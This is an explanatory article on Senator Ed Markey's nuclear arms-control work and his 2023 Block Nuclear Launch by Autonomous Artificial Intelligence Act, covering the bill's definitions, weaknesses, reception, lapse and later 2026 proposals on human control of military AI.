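# Ed Markey from nuclear arms control to AI: the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act

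## Markey's nuclear arms-control record since the freeze campaign

Edward J. Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, entered the House of Representatives in November 1976, moved to the Senate in July 2013, and won a third full Senate term in November 2026, at age 80. He is best known for his work on climate and energy, but his interest in nuclear weapons is older. In the early 1980s he led the House effort for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. In April 2023 he and three House members, Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. By then Markey had spent four decades trying to limit the arsenal, its cost and the president's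 freedom to use it.

### Who can order a launch

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service treats this authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule a launch order. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) also traces part of the authority to a federal statute that lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver nuclear weapons to the Defense Department for any use the president considers necessary for national defense. The source of the authority matters to anyone who wants to restrict launches, because Congress can amend a statute but cannot remove a constitutional power through legislation.

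The order passes through nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment the United States uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order and carry out a launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 ground, air and space systems. If these systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's top military officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who describe the attack and the possible responses. A military aide stays close to the president with a satchel, the "football", that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president chooses a plan, proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which prepares and launches the weapons.

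This process has to be quick because a missile from Russian territory would arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Officers must follow legal orders, and the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The same process applies to first use, meaning the use of a nuclear weapon before an adversary has used one. The laws of armed conflict are the only legal barrier to it.

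### What Congress can pass

To make a law, both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Members can also pass a sense of Congress, a statement of opinion with no binding force. The two are easy to confuse in the freeze debate because supporters used joint resolutions, which follow the same process as a bill even when they only state what negotiators should seek.

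A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it under a new number. That is why so many of Markey's bills exist in several versions with different years in their titles.

Congress passes a defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), every year, so members try to attach smaller bills to it as amendments when those bills stall in committee. The NDAA authorizes spending by the Defense Department and on the Energy Department's defense work, which includes building and maintaining warheads. Separate appropriations acts supply the money.

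### The freeze in Congress, 1982 to 1984

Randall Forsberg, the founder of a disarmament research institute, proposed the freeze in a 1980 memorandum, "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", and voters in western Massachusetts approved the first freeze referenda that November. In March 1982 Markey and Silvio Conte, a Massachusetts Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in the House, H.J.Res. 433. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, sponsored the Senate version. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982) explained to members at the time that the resolution called for an immediate halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and aircraft that deliver them.

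President Reagan backed a rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner. It also called for a "freeze", but only after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels, and until then the United States could keep building weapons. In the spring of 1982, the Jackson–Warner resolution had 61 Senate sponsors and the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution had 20, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*.

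Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority" and that a freeze would therefore keep the United States in second place and leave Moscow no reason to negotiate. Freeze supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal, which made it the right time for a freeze. Kennedy mocked the plan to build more weapons in order to have fewer as "voodoo arms control".

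Lowenthal and Freedman found that neither side was clearly ahead. The United States led in total warheads and the accuracy of its land-based missiles, while the Soviet Union led in launchers, explosive power and missile payload. Soviet forces were also newer, so American weapons would have aged first under a freeze. This gave Reagan's objection some support but fell well short of showing general Soviet superiority. A freeze would also have been difficult to verify. Each side could count the other's deployed missiles and watch its flight tests from a distance, but could not easily monitor factory production. A production ban would probably have needed on-site inspections of a kind the Soviet Union had often resisted.

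On June 12, 1982, Markey spoke to about a million people who had gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a nuclear freeze. Congress was more divided. On June 9 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had voted 12–5 for a resolution that praised Reagan's own arms-reduction proposal and did not mention a freeze. On June 23 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 28–8 for a freeze resolution, H.J.Res. 521. It was a new text sponsored by Representative Clement Zablocki, and it went to the floor in place of Markey's.

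The House debated the freeze resolution on August 5. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute that called for sharp reductions to equal levels first and a freeze afterwards. *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982), in Voteview's database of congressional votes, shows that the substitute passed 204–202. If one member had switched sides, it would have failed on a tie. Broomfield's text also reaffirmed an existing law against any arms agreement that left the United States with smaller forces than the Soviet Union, repeating Reagan's worry about inferiority almost word for word. The House then passed the amended resolution 273–125, with a title that still called for "a mutual and verifiable freeze". Reagan congratulated the House that evening.

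Freeze measures passed in 25 of the 28 places that voted on them in November 1982. The old resolutions lapsed when a new Congress began in January 1983, so Markey introduced H.J.Res. 2 and Zablocki introduced H.J.Res. 13. The House again took up Zablocki's.

Opponents tried to weaken the freeze resolution by amendment. In March they lost votes on two proposals, one to let Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating reductions (215–209) and one to exempt his new missiles and bombers (226–195). NZPA-Reuter's wire report on the debate, *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, quotes Markey as telling them that if they wanted to build "first-strike weapons, that's fine", but that his side did not.

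Opponents of the freeze had more success on the final day, May 4, when an amendment by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, passed 221–203. It required that reductions follow the freeze "within a reasonable specified period of time as determined by negotiators". NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that both sides agreed the freeze would end if the reductions did not come in time. The opponents then let the resolution come to a vote, and it passed 278–149.

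That margin overstates support for the freeze that Markey had first proposed. By May the text had gained many exceptions, summarized in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983). It excluded submarines, allowed each side to replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type, and permitted American modernization until both countries had ratified an agreement. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment, repeated that he would not "lock the United States into a position of inferiority", and called the rest "so internally inconsistent that interpretation is difficult". His criticism of the drafting had some merit, but even a clear text would not have been binding, since it only set goals for talks that the president's own negotiators were conducting.

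The Republican Senate never adopted the freeze. Kennedy offered it as an amendment to another measure on October 31, 1983, and the Senate voted 58–40 to table it, which kills an amendment without a vote on its merits. This was the Senate's first vote on the freeze, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). Kennedy tried again a year later, on a bill to raise the debt limit, and lost 55–42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654* (1984).

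The freeze did not become law, and its other effects are disputed. In his later bills, Markey credits the movement with creating the political will for the arms treaties that followed. The evidence from 1982 supports a narrower claim. Time reported that public feeling had pushed the administration toward arms talks sooner than some diplomatic experts would have liked.

### Spending, testing and missile defense

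Markey's later bills mostly targeted funding instead of urging action. In February 2012, while still in the House, he and 34 colleagues introduced the Smarter Approach to Nuclear Expenditures (SANE) Act, which would have cut $100 billion from nuclear weapons programs over ten years. In a one-minute floor speech, *The Smarter Approach to Nuclear Expenditures (SANE) Act*, Markey (2012) argued that a single submarine with 96 nuclear bombs could destroy every major city in Iran, China and North Korea, and asked why the United States needed up to 14 new submarines.

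He brought the bill to the Senate in 2014 and has reintroduced it since, with a smaller target of $75 billion in 2019. The September 2025 version would cap Columbia-class submarines at eight, down from a planned 12; land-based missiles at 150, down from over 400; and deployed strategic warheads at 1,000, down from roughly 1,500, according to Senator Markey's office's *Sens. Markey, Sanders Introduce Legislation to Save Billions on Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Smarter Approaches to Nuclear Expenditures Act* (2025), would also end work on the Sentinel, the next land-based missile, and forbid spending on missile defenses in space. The 2025 bill had one cosponsor, the independent Bernie Sanders. No version has become law.

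In June 2020, Markey revived the freeze proposal in the Hastening Arms Limitation Talks Act, or HALT Act, which he wrote with Representative James McGovern, also of Massachusetts. He announced it 38 years to the week after the Central Park rally, and his office's *Senator Markey and Rep. McGovern Lead Expansive Legislation* (2020) presented it as "a 21st century nuclear freeze movement". Most of the bill is a statement of policy. The second version, the U.S. Senate's *Hastening Arms Limitations Talks Act of 2021* (2021), would have committed the United States to seek a verifiable freeze among all the nuclear powers and an agreement not to keep forces ready to launch on a warning of attack.

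One binding provision of the HALT Act would have barred federal funding for an explosive nuclear test until the president had reported a change in the condition of the stockpile and Congress had passed a joint resolution approving the test. Markey had used a joint resolution in 1983 to express a wish, whereas the HALT Act made one a requirement for funding a test. The 2021 House bill had four sponsors, all Democrats, and died after its referral to committee. Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, reintroduced the bill in December 2025.

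One of the 2020 bill's requests was a five-year extension of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. President Biden agreed to the extension with Russia in February 2021, though not because of the bill. *As Trump Pushes Reckless Nuclear Policy, Senator Markey and Rep. McGovern Reintroduce* (2025), from Senator Markey's office, described the treaty as "on the verge of extinction." The new HALT Act called for a return to on-site inspections and for a successor treaty two months before the extension ran out on February 5, 2026.

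A few weeks earlier, in late October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to resume nuclear weapons testing after a 33-year halt. Markey responded with the U.S. Senate's *No Nuclear Testing Act of 2025* (2025), which would deny funds for any explosive test. It was unclear what Trump had ordered. Gardner, reporting for Reuters, noted that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, would conduct such tests, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the plan involved no nuclear explosions. Markey wrote to Trump in November that even one small American test would invite Russia and China to hold many large ones, from which they would learn more. The United States has tested more than all other countries combined and spends $25 billion a year maintaining its warheads without explosions, so it has the least to gain from a general return to testing, whether or not one favors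 disarmament.

Markey does much of this work as a co-chair of the Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control Working Group, with Merkley and Representatives John Garamendi and Don Beyer. In 2026 its main target was Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a missile defense system with interceptors in space. In September 2025 Markey had proposed an NDAA amendment to withhold money for the interceptors until the Pentagon produced a deployment plan, a realistic cost estimate and assurances that the system would not set off an arms race with Russia and China. The amendment did not stop the program. By June 2026 SpaceX was winning Golden Dome contracts worth billions, and the co-chairs were writing to the secretary of defense to ask how many missiles the system was supposed to intercept, though they could not compel an answer. They contrasted the administration's $185 billion figure with a Congressional Budget Office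 estimate of $1.2 trillion, according to Senator Markey's office (2026).

Nearly all of Markey's partners on these bills have been Democrats. An exception is Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, with whom he first introduced a 2019 bill requiring a vote of Congress before any nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia takes effect.

### The first-use bills with Ted Lieu

Markey's partnership with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, began with the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which they introduced on September 27, 2016, the day after a presidential debate that had touched on first use. The bill would forbid the president to launch a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. *Congressman Lieu and Senator Markey Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear* (2016), the announcement from Markey's office, named Donald Trump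 as a reason for urgency. Lieu has since stressed that they started under President Obama and meant the rule for any president. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, supported the bill, saying that he could not imagine a situation in which he would have recommended striking first.

The bill would limit a single person's power to decide on a first-use strike by barring federal funds for such a strike without the declaration. It would not change the arsenal or save money.

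The bill's reach depends on how it defines a first-use strike. According to LegiScan's *US HB6179* (2016), the 2016 House bill counted a strike as first use if the president had not determined that the enemy had launched nuclear weapons first. The president therefore decided whether the restriction applied. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) counts a strike as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. It is unclear whether missiles still in the air would meet that definition. If they do not, the president would have to wait for them to land before replying, and would no longer face the ten-minute decision that the Cold War system was built around.

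Some analysts would welcome that because the United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and a president who cannot launch in haste has time to find out whether a warning is real. Others answer that no president would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The bill's sponsors hold that a first strike without a declaration of war already violates the Constitution, because only Congress can declare war. Defenders of the present system say the president's authority to launch comes from the role of commander in chief. No version of the bill has become law, so Congress has not had to settle the dispute.

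The 2016 House bill died in committee, as did its successor in the next Congress. Markey and Lieu reintroduced the legislation in 2019. In January 2025 the Senate bill had six cosponsors, five Democrats and Sanders, and later that year Markey also drafted it as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The current version will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 3, 2027.

Markey reintroduced the first-strike bill between those attempts, on April 14, 2023, with Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine as the new argument. Senator Markey's office's *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023) illustrated what a president acting alone might do by retelling an allegation by former aides that a drunken Richard Nixon ordered a nuclear strike on North Korea in 1969 and that the order was disregarded. Markey and Lieu introduced their AI bill later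 that month.

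## What the 2023 bill would have banned, and how it was received

Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act on April 26, 2023. Senators Merkley, Sanders and Elizabeth Warren cosponsored it. The five-page bill has only one binding provision, a single sentence that would bar federal spending on nuclear launches by machines without human control. It would not change the president's authority to order a launch, including the kind of first strike that Markey and Lieu's other bill would restrict.

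### Findings and sense of Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* opens with nine findings, which explain the bill but impose no duties. Some concern the laws of war and the effects of nuclear war. The findings on existing policy matter more, because the sponsors presented the bill as a way to turn that policy into law.

One of them cites Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's internal policy on autonomy in weapons systems, with the date of the original 2012 directive but the wording of the January 2023 revision. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator", and the revision dropped the word "human". The error is harmless because the revised directive defines an operator as a person.

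The sponsors also quote the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, which commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress had set up, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorize nuclear use and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In February 2023 the State Department asked all countries, in a non-binding Political Declaration, to keep human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions.

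"Informing" plausibly covers the warnings and analysis that reach a president before any order, but the bill's ban does not cover them. The sponsors' press release, which Framingham Source published, described the bill as codifying the department's existing policy, but the ban would codify only part of it.

A nonbinding sense of Congress follows the findings. It declares that nuclear weapons systems without meaningful human control cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The binding section never mentions AI, although most people would expect a rule like the second declaration from the bill's title.

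### The funding ban and its definitions

That section would bar the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that lacks meaningful human control. The ban would apply in every fiscal year and to every agency. Directive 3000.09 is narrower and does not bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. In *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, the most detailed legal analysis of the bill, the law professors Deeks and Waxman (2023) observed that the ban would cover retaliation as well as first use.

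The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, such a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service notes that this definition depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. A crude set of switches could therefore qualify, while a very capable AI model that only gave advice would not. The bill provides its own definition of meaningful human control, which is human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and "the time, location, and manner of use".

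These definitions seem to contradict each other. If an autonomous system by definition picks and attacks targets without an operator, it is hard to see how a person could control its choice of targets. On a strict reading, no system could meet both definitions, so the ban would cover every autonomous weapons system.

The contradiction lessens because the directive's definition depends on what a system *can* do, so it includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Scharre (2023), the official who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot have modes with different levels of autonomy. A person could keep control of such a system by using it only in a mode where people choose the targets.

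The bill does not settle whether a power of veto would be enough, or whether a person could exercise control years in advance by writing the machine's instructions. Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, raised the same difficulty in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). He called meaningful human control open to interpretation, especially because some people argue that designers can build the checks into the weapon.

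The bill fixes the directive's definition as it stands on the day of enactment. Had Congress passed the bill in 2023, the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting the directive. But Congress would have had to amend the law to cover any system that the 2023 definition missed. The definition is also fixed only at enactment, so an administration that rewrote the directive first could choose the definition. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive in June 2026, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Even after enactment there might be a gap, because the directive takes the meaning of "weapon system" from a separate Pentagon dictionary, which the bill does not mention.

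The bill has no reporting requirement, no means of verification and no penalty. Congress would have to rely on the Pentagon to disclose that a forbidden system existed. The bill also bars only use, so it would not stop anyone from developing or building such a system. This is a serious weakness, because enforcement after a nuclear launch would be worthless. Deeks and Waxman suggested that Congress could prohibit spending on development instead.

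### Three imagined systems

The ban would not cover a model that reads satellite and radar data and alerts the president to incoming missiles. Such a model selects no targets and fires nothing, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The ban would not apply even if the warning were false and the president ordered a launch because of it. The policy in the Nuclear Posture Review would probably require a person to take part in assessing the warning, but the bill would not make that requirement law.

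Under the U.S. Department of Defense definitions, a weapon can find potential targets, show them to an operator and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator decides which to select. So the bill would allow software that proposes nuclear targets for an officer to approve. It would do so even if the officer approved two hundred targets in a minute, because neither the department's definition nor the bill sets a minimum for how much thought an approval needs. Under the targeting clause, the ban could apply if the software's choices went straight into a launch plan without anyone deciding on them, even if a person gave the final order to fire.

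The last system launches by itself when missile crews lose contact with national leaders. The Soviet Union built one called Perimeter in the 1980s. Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther describe it in 19FortyFive's *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation*. An American Perimeter looks like what the sponsors wanted to forbid, and the ban would plainly apply if the system chose its own targets.

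But American war plans already exist, and people could load the targets in advance, leaving the machine to decide only whether and when to fire. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to automate the "timing of when to fire" as long as an operator has selected the targets. A government lawyer could therefore argue that this Perimeter was not an autonomous weapons system. If so, the bill's requirement of human control over the time of use would not apply, because it covers only autonomous systems.

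There are good answers to that argument. Replacing a president's order is much more than timing a shot, and the planners who chose the targets may not be the weapon's operators. Still, the bill should not have left its central case open to dispute. In July 2023 Lieu proposed a more tightly worded NDAA amendment, which would have required the Pentagon to ensure that "meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon", according to Fox News, whether or not the weapon met the directive's definition of autonomy.

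### Why the sponsors acted in 2023

The sponsors said they wanted to protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy". They did not allege that the Pentagon was planning to give AI control of a launch. Markey said that "humans hold the power alone to command, control, and launch nuclear weapons" and that this had to remain so in "an increasingly digital age".

Lieu talked more about AI itself. He said that it was developing extremely fast, that its future role in society was unclear, and that Congress needed "responsible foresight". On Twitter he wrote that AI had made people's lives better but "can also kill us".

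Buck, the only Republican among the four, said that military uses of AI could be appropriate, but he called deploying nuclear weapons with AI and without a human chain of command "reckless, dangerous". In a Fox News interview, he said that Congress had not been looking at AI for a long time, and he mentioned science-fiction films in which AI takes over.

Markey did not name an event that drew him to AI in any of his statements from that spring. The commission's recommendation dated from 2021, so it cannot explain the timing. Washington's attention to AI probably explains it better. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) placed the bill in a "flurry" of congressional activity that followed rapid advances in AI. Markey had also reintroduced his first-strike bill twelve days earlier. In The Verge's *Lawmakers propose banning AI from singlehandedly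 launching nuclear weapons*, Robertson noted that the AI bill gave the sponsors a chance to highlight their other nuclear legislation.

In July, near the anniversary of the first nuclear test, Markey called the military use of increasingly powerful AI "a new kind of nuclear threat", Fox News (2023) reported. By then he had filed over a dozen amendments to the NDAA. One would have added the AI ban, and others would have advanced disarmament or moved money from nuclear weapons to vaccine research. He was presenting AI as one more nuclear danger and had not yet made a general case for regulating it.

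### Press and expert reaction

The bill got friendly coverage from outlets that seldom agree. Common Dreams (2023), a progressive site, and Fox News both relied largely on the sponsors' statements. Some reports made the ban sound wider than it was. MeriTalk (2023), a trade publication, described it as preventing AI from "having a role in making nuclear launch decisions", which would rule out the advisory tools that the text allows. Common Dreams also cited Stanford's annual AI Index, in which 36% of surveyed AI experts worried that automated systems could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". That phrase describes how bad the outcome might be, so the figure gives little idea of how many of those experts feared an AI launching nuclear weapons.

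The 2023 bill had fewer outside endorsements than the first-use bill, which a former secretary of defense supported. The press release for the 2023 bill listed the Senate cosponsors but no former officials or arms-control groups.

Two experts gave the bill qualified support in comments to Thalen for the Daily Dot report *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*. Ian Stewart, who directed the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, called the risk of an AI launch "generally overplayed" but thought a considered American approach might persuade adversaries to adopt similar policies. Nina Schick, an author on generative AI, considered the bill an important step, but she wanted lawmakers to worry less about robots losing control and more about the AI products already reaching hundreds of millions of people.

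### The objection that policy already forbade it

Robertson's article carried the subheading "Yes, this is already banned". Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, similarly told Fox News that the Pentagon would always have a human making the final decision. If so, the bill would not have changed what the military was doing in 2023.

The sponsors replied that a policy lasts only as long as an administration wants it. The history of Directive 3000.09 supports this. Scharre pointed out that when the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, it stopped requiring that testing "ensure" that weapons work as intended and required only that testing "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The Pentagon also kept a clause that lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, and made such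 a waiver easier to request. Congress did not vote on any of these decisions. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal in 2026 that executive branch directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without congressional approval.

Trump's order of June 2026 is stronger evidence that the policy was not secure, but it does not show that anyone wanted an automated nuclear launch, because it concerned autonomous weapons in general and called for "rigorous oversight". The reply also works only if the statute preserves the whole policy, and this bill would have left the "informing" half to the executive branch.

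### Deterrence and the president's powers

McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, and Lowther, his colleague at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, opposed the bill outright. They argued in 19FortyFive that the United States should stop telling Russia and China what it will not do. In their view, an automated system makes retaliation more certain, and an enemy is less likely to strike first if it cannot be sure of preventing retaliation. They added that hypersonic weapons were shortening the time available for a decision, and that the bill would hold back machine learning that could make nuclear command and control faster and more accurate.

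The complaint about machine learning rests on a misreading of the bill, which would not restrict software that processes data or speeds up communications. The deterrence argument is more serious, because McGiffin and Lowther wanted to keep the option of an automated response. They proposed that a president decide before a crisis how to respond to particular attacks, leaving the system to detect an attack and carry out the decision. They compared this to the medical instructions that patients leave in case they become incapacitated.

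The comparison leaves out the risk of detection errors. A doctor can examine a patient before following the instructions, while an automated launch is meant to happen without anyone having to check. False alarms have happened, and according to Parke (2023), people averted disaster by trusting their own judgment over the machines' information. Automation might add to deterrence if the country's leaders were dead, but even while they were alive, it would remove the person who might recognize a mistake.

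McGiffin and Lowther also called it naive to expect Russia and China to follow an American ban. Later events partly contradict them on China. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* recounts. Their agreement suggests that the subject was open to negotiation, but it does not show that diplomacy required the bill, because they reached it without an American statute.

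Deeks and Waxman asked whether Congress had the power to pass such a law, and took no position on its merits. One objection is that the commander in chief decides how to fight, so Congress cannot dictate how a president uses a weapon the country already owns. Another is that a president may choose who carries out military functions, and perhaps may choose a machine. Supporters could answer that the bill protects the chain of command by keeping the decision to launch with the president.

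Deeks and Waxman thought claims of exclusive presidential power over tactics were often overstated. They found only one earlier law that restricted the use of an existing weapon. It covered anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed it before it changed anything. They considered a ban on development safer because the Constitution gives Congress the power to create military forces, and therefore a say over which weapons those forces have. They also expected that a president could sign the 2023 version while reserving the right to ignore it in wartime.

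### AI advice under time pressure

Other analysts see a greater danger in a president acting on bad advice from a machine. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) noted that most military AI supports decisions instead of making them. In tasks such as target selection, however, people may lack the time and independence to assess what the software recommends. A president with less than ten minutes to respond to a reported attack would be in an even worse position. He could have full legal control and still have no practical way to question the analysis.

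The targeting clause would offer only limited protection. It would go further than a ban on automated launches by stopping software from selecting nuclear targets on its own. But as long as a person made the selection, the clause would not stop software from presenting a single option with great confidence, leaving out the alternatives or misjudging the warning that began the crisis.

One argument for leaving advice out of the bill is that a flat ban on AI in warning systems might deny a president information that could prevent a mistaken launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that many of the experts who fear AI's effect on nuclear decisions also see possible benefits, including better early warning. But Congress could have acted short of a ban by requiring the Pentagon to report where it used AI in warning and planning, or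 to test whether officers could catch the software's errors in the time a real attack would allow.

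## How the bill lapsed and its rule returned in 2026

Congress never passed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, although some later accounts call it a law. Lieu introduced the House version, H.R. 2894, on April 26, 2023, the day the sponsors announced the bill. Markey formally introduced the Senate version, S. 1394, on May 1. Neither version got out of committee.

### Two years without a vote

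The House bill attracted 25 cosponsors, 20 Democrats and 5 Republicans, according to *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation. That was unusually broad support for a bill connected with Markey's nuclear work. The 2021 House version of his HALT Act had only four sponsors. The Senate version of the AI bill had only Merkley, Warren and Sanders as cosponsors, so all of its Republican support was in the House. Buck, the Republican who had helped introduce the bill, resigned from Congress in March 2024.

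The tracker lists no action on either bill after its introduction. Most bills end this way, and without a vote there is no record of how many members opposed the idea and how many had other priorities. Markey and Lieu had also offered amendments to the NDAA in the summer of 2023, but these did not put a binding ban into law. Both bills expired with the 118th Congress on January 3, 2025. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the Senate text as defunct.

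Markey reintroduced his main nuclear bills in 2025, but he does not appear to have reintroduced the AI bill. In a mid-2026 survey of proposals on military AI, Liang named five new bills from other Democrats and mentioned Markey's only as a 2023 effort.

### Commitments without a ban

By the time the bill expired, the executive branch and Congress had each endorsed part of its principle in a weaker form. Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not targeting or the warnings that reach a president beforehand. It also created no legal duty and no way for either country to check on the other.

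In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Those safeguards include the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. If "positive" means that a person has to do something, a machine that launched unless an officer stopped it would violate the policy. The 2023 bill had left open whether the power to veto a launch was enough human control.

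The statement is weaker than the bill in most other ways. It does not forbid any spending or set a penalty, and an administration could depart from it without breaking a specific prohibition. It also concerns how the military carries out a decision more than who or what makes the decision. Still, it was the first rule about AI and nuclear launches that Congress had written into an enacted defense bill. The sponsors of a binding ban could now say they were asking Congress to enforce its own stated policy.

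### Markey's letter on Anthropic

Markey returned to human control in February 2026, in a dispute about conventional weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon had awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and then asked all four to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, whose model the Pentagon already used on classified systems, wanted two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that can engage targets without meaningful human decision-making.

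The Pentagon gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop these requests, Senator Markey's office reported. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would cancel the contract and label the company a "supply chain risk", and might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. Markey and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that day. In the letter, released by Senator Markey's office (2026), they called the threats retaliatory and inconsistent, since the label implied that the company was a danger and using the Act implied that its product was indispensable. They asked the Pentagon to negotiate enforceable safeguards with all of its AI contractors.

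Most of the letter concerns the abuse of government power and the administration's record on surveillance. In the passage on weapons, the senators wrote that "life-and-death decisions to use deadly force must remain in human hands". This extends the 2023 bill's principle from nuclear weapons to all lethal weapons, though the senators mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor the bill.

The letter did not change the outcome. Anthropic kept its conditions, and the Pentagon applied the label. By early May, the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. If a contractor refuses to allow a use of its model, the military can buy another company's. The senators had partly anticipated this, writing that the government itself should mandate these protections. By May, several of their colleagues were drafting bills to require them.

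### The Slotkin and Gillibrand bills

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, announced her bill in mid-March. In the ABC News report *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, Nathan Lee (2026) noted how closely it followed Anthropic's demands. The bill would require a person to decide "when and how" to launch autonomous weapons and would forbid the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance. Under its nuclear provision, according to Slotkin's press release, a nuclear decision "rests solely with the Commander in Chief".

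That wording would prevent a machine from making the decision, but it fits poorly with the rest of Markey's record. He and Lieu have argued since 2016 that the president should not be able to order a first strike alone. If Congress passed a law giving the decision "solely" to the president, defenders of the present system could cite it as approval of the authority that the first-use bill would restrict. The 2023 AI bill avoided this problem by not specifying which person should decide.

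Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, was more concerned about AI's role in targeting. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on April 30, after news reports that American strikes had hit schools in the war with Iran, she told Hegseth that the Pentagon had not yet promised to keep AI from making "final targeting determinations". Hegseth had said that AI was improving "targeting cycles", among other things.

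Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped write the military's current AI policy, told ABC News that in 2019 an AI model could count the people in a drone image. Newer models, he said, can detect that none of those people were there the day before, link them to nearby vehicles and weapons, and recommend which artillery unit should strike. Allen considered the existing safeguards effective, but said the policy does not forbid new autonomous weapons and only subjects them to extra technical and procedural review.

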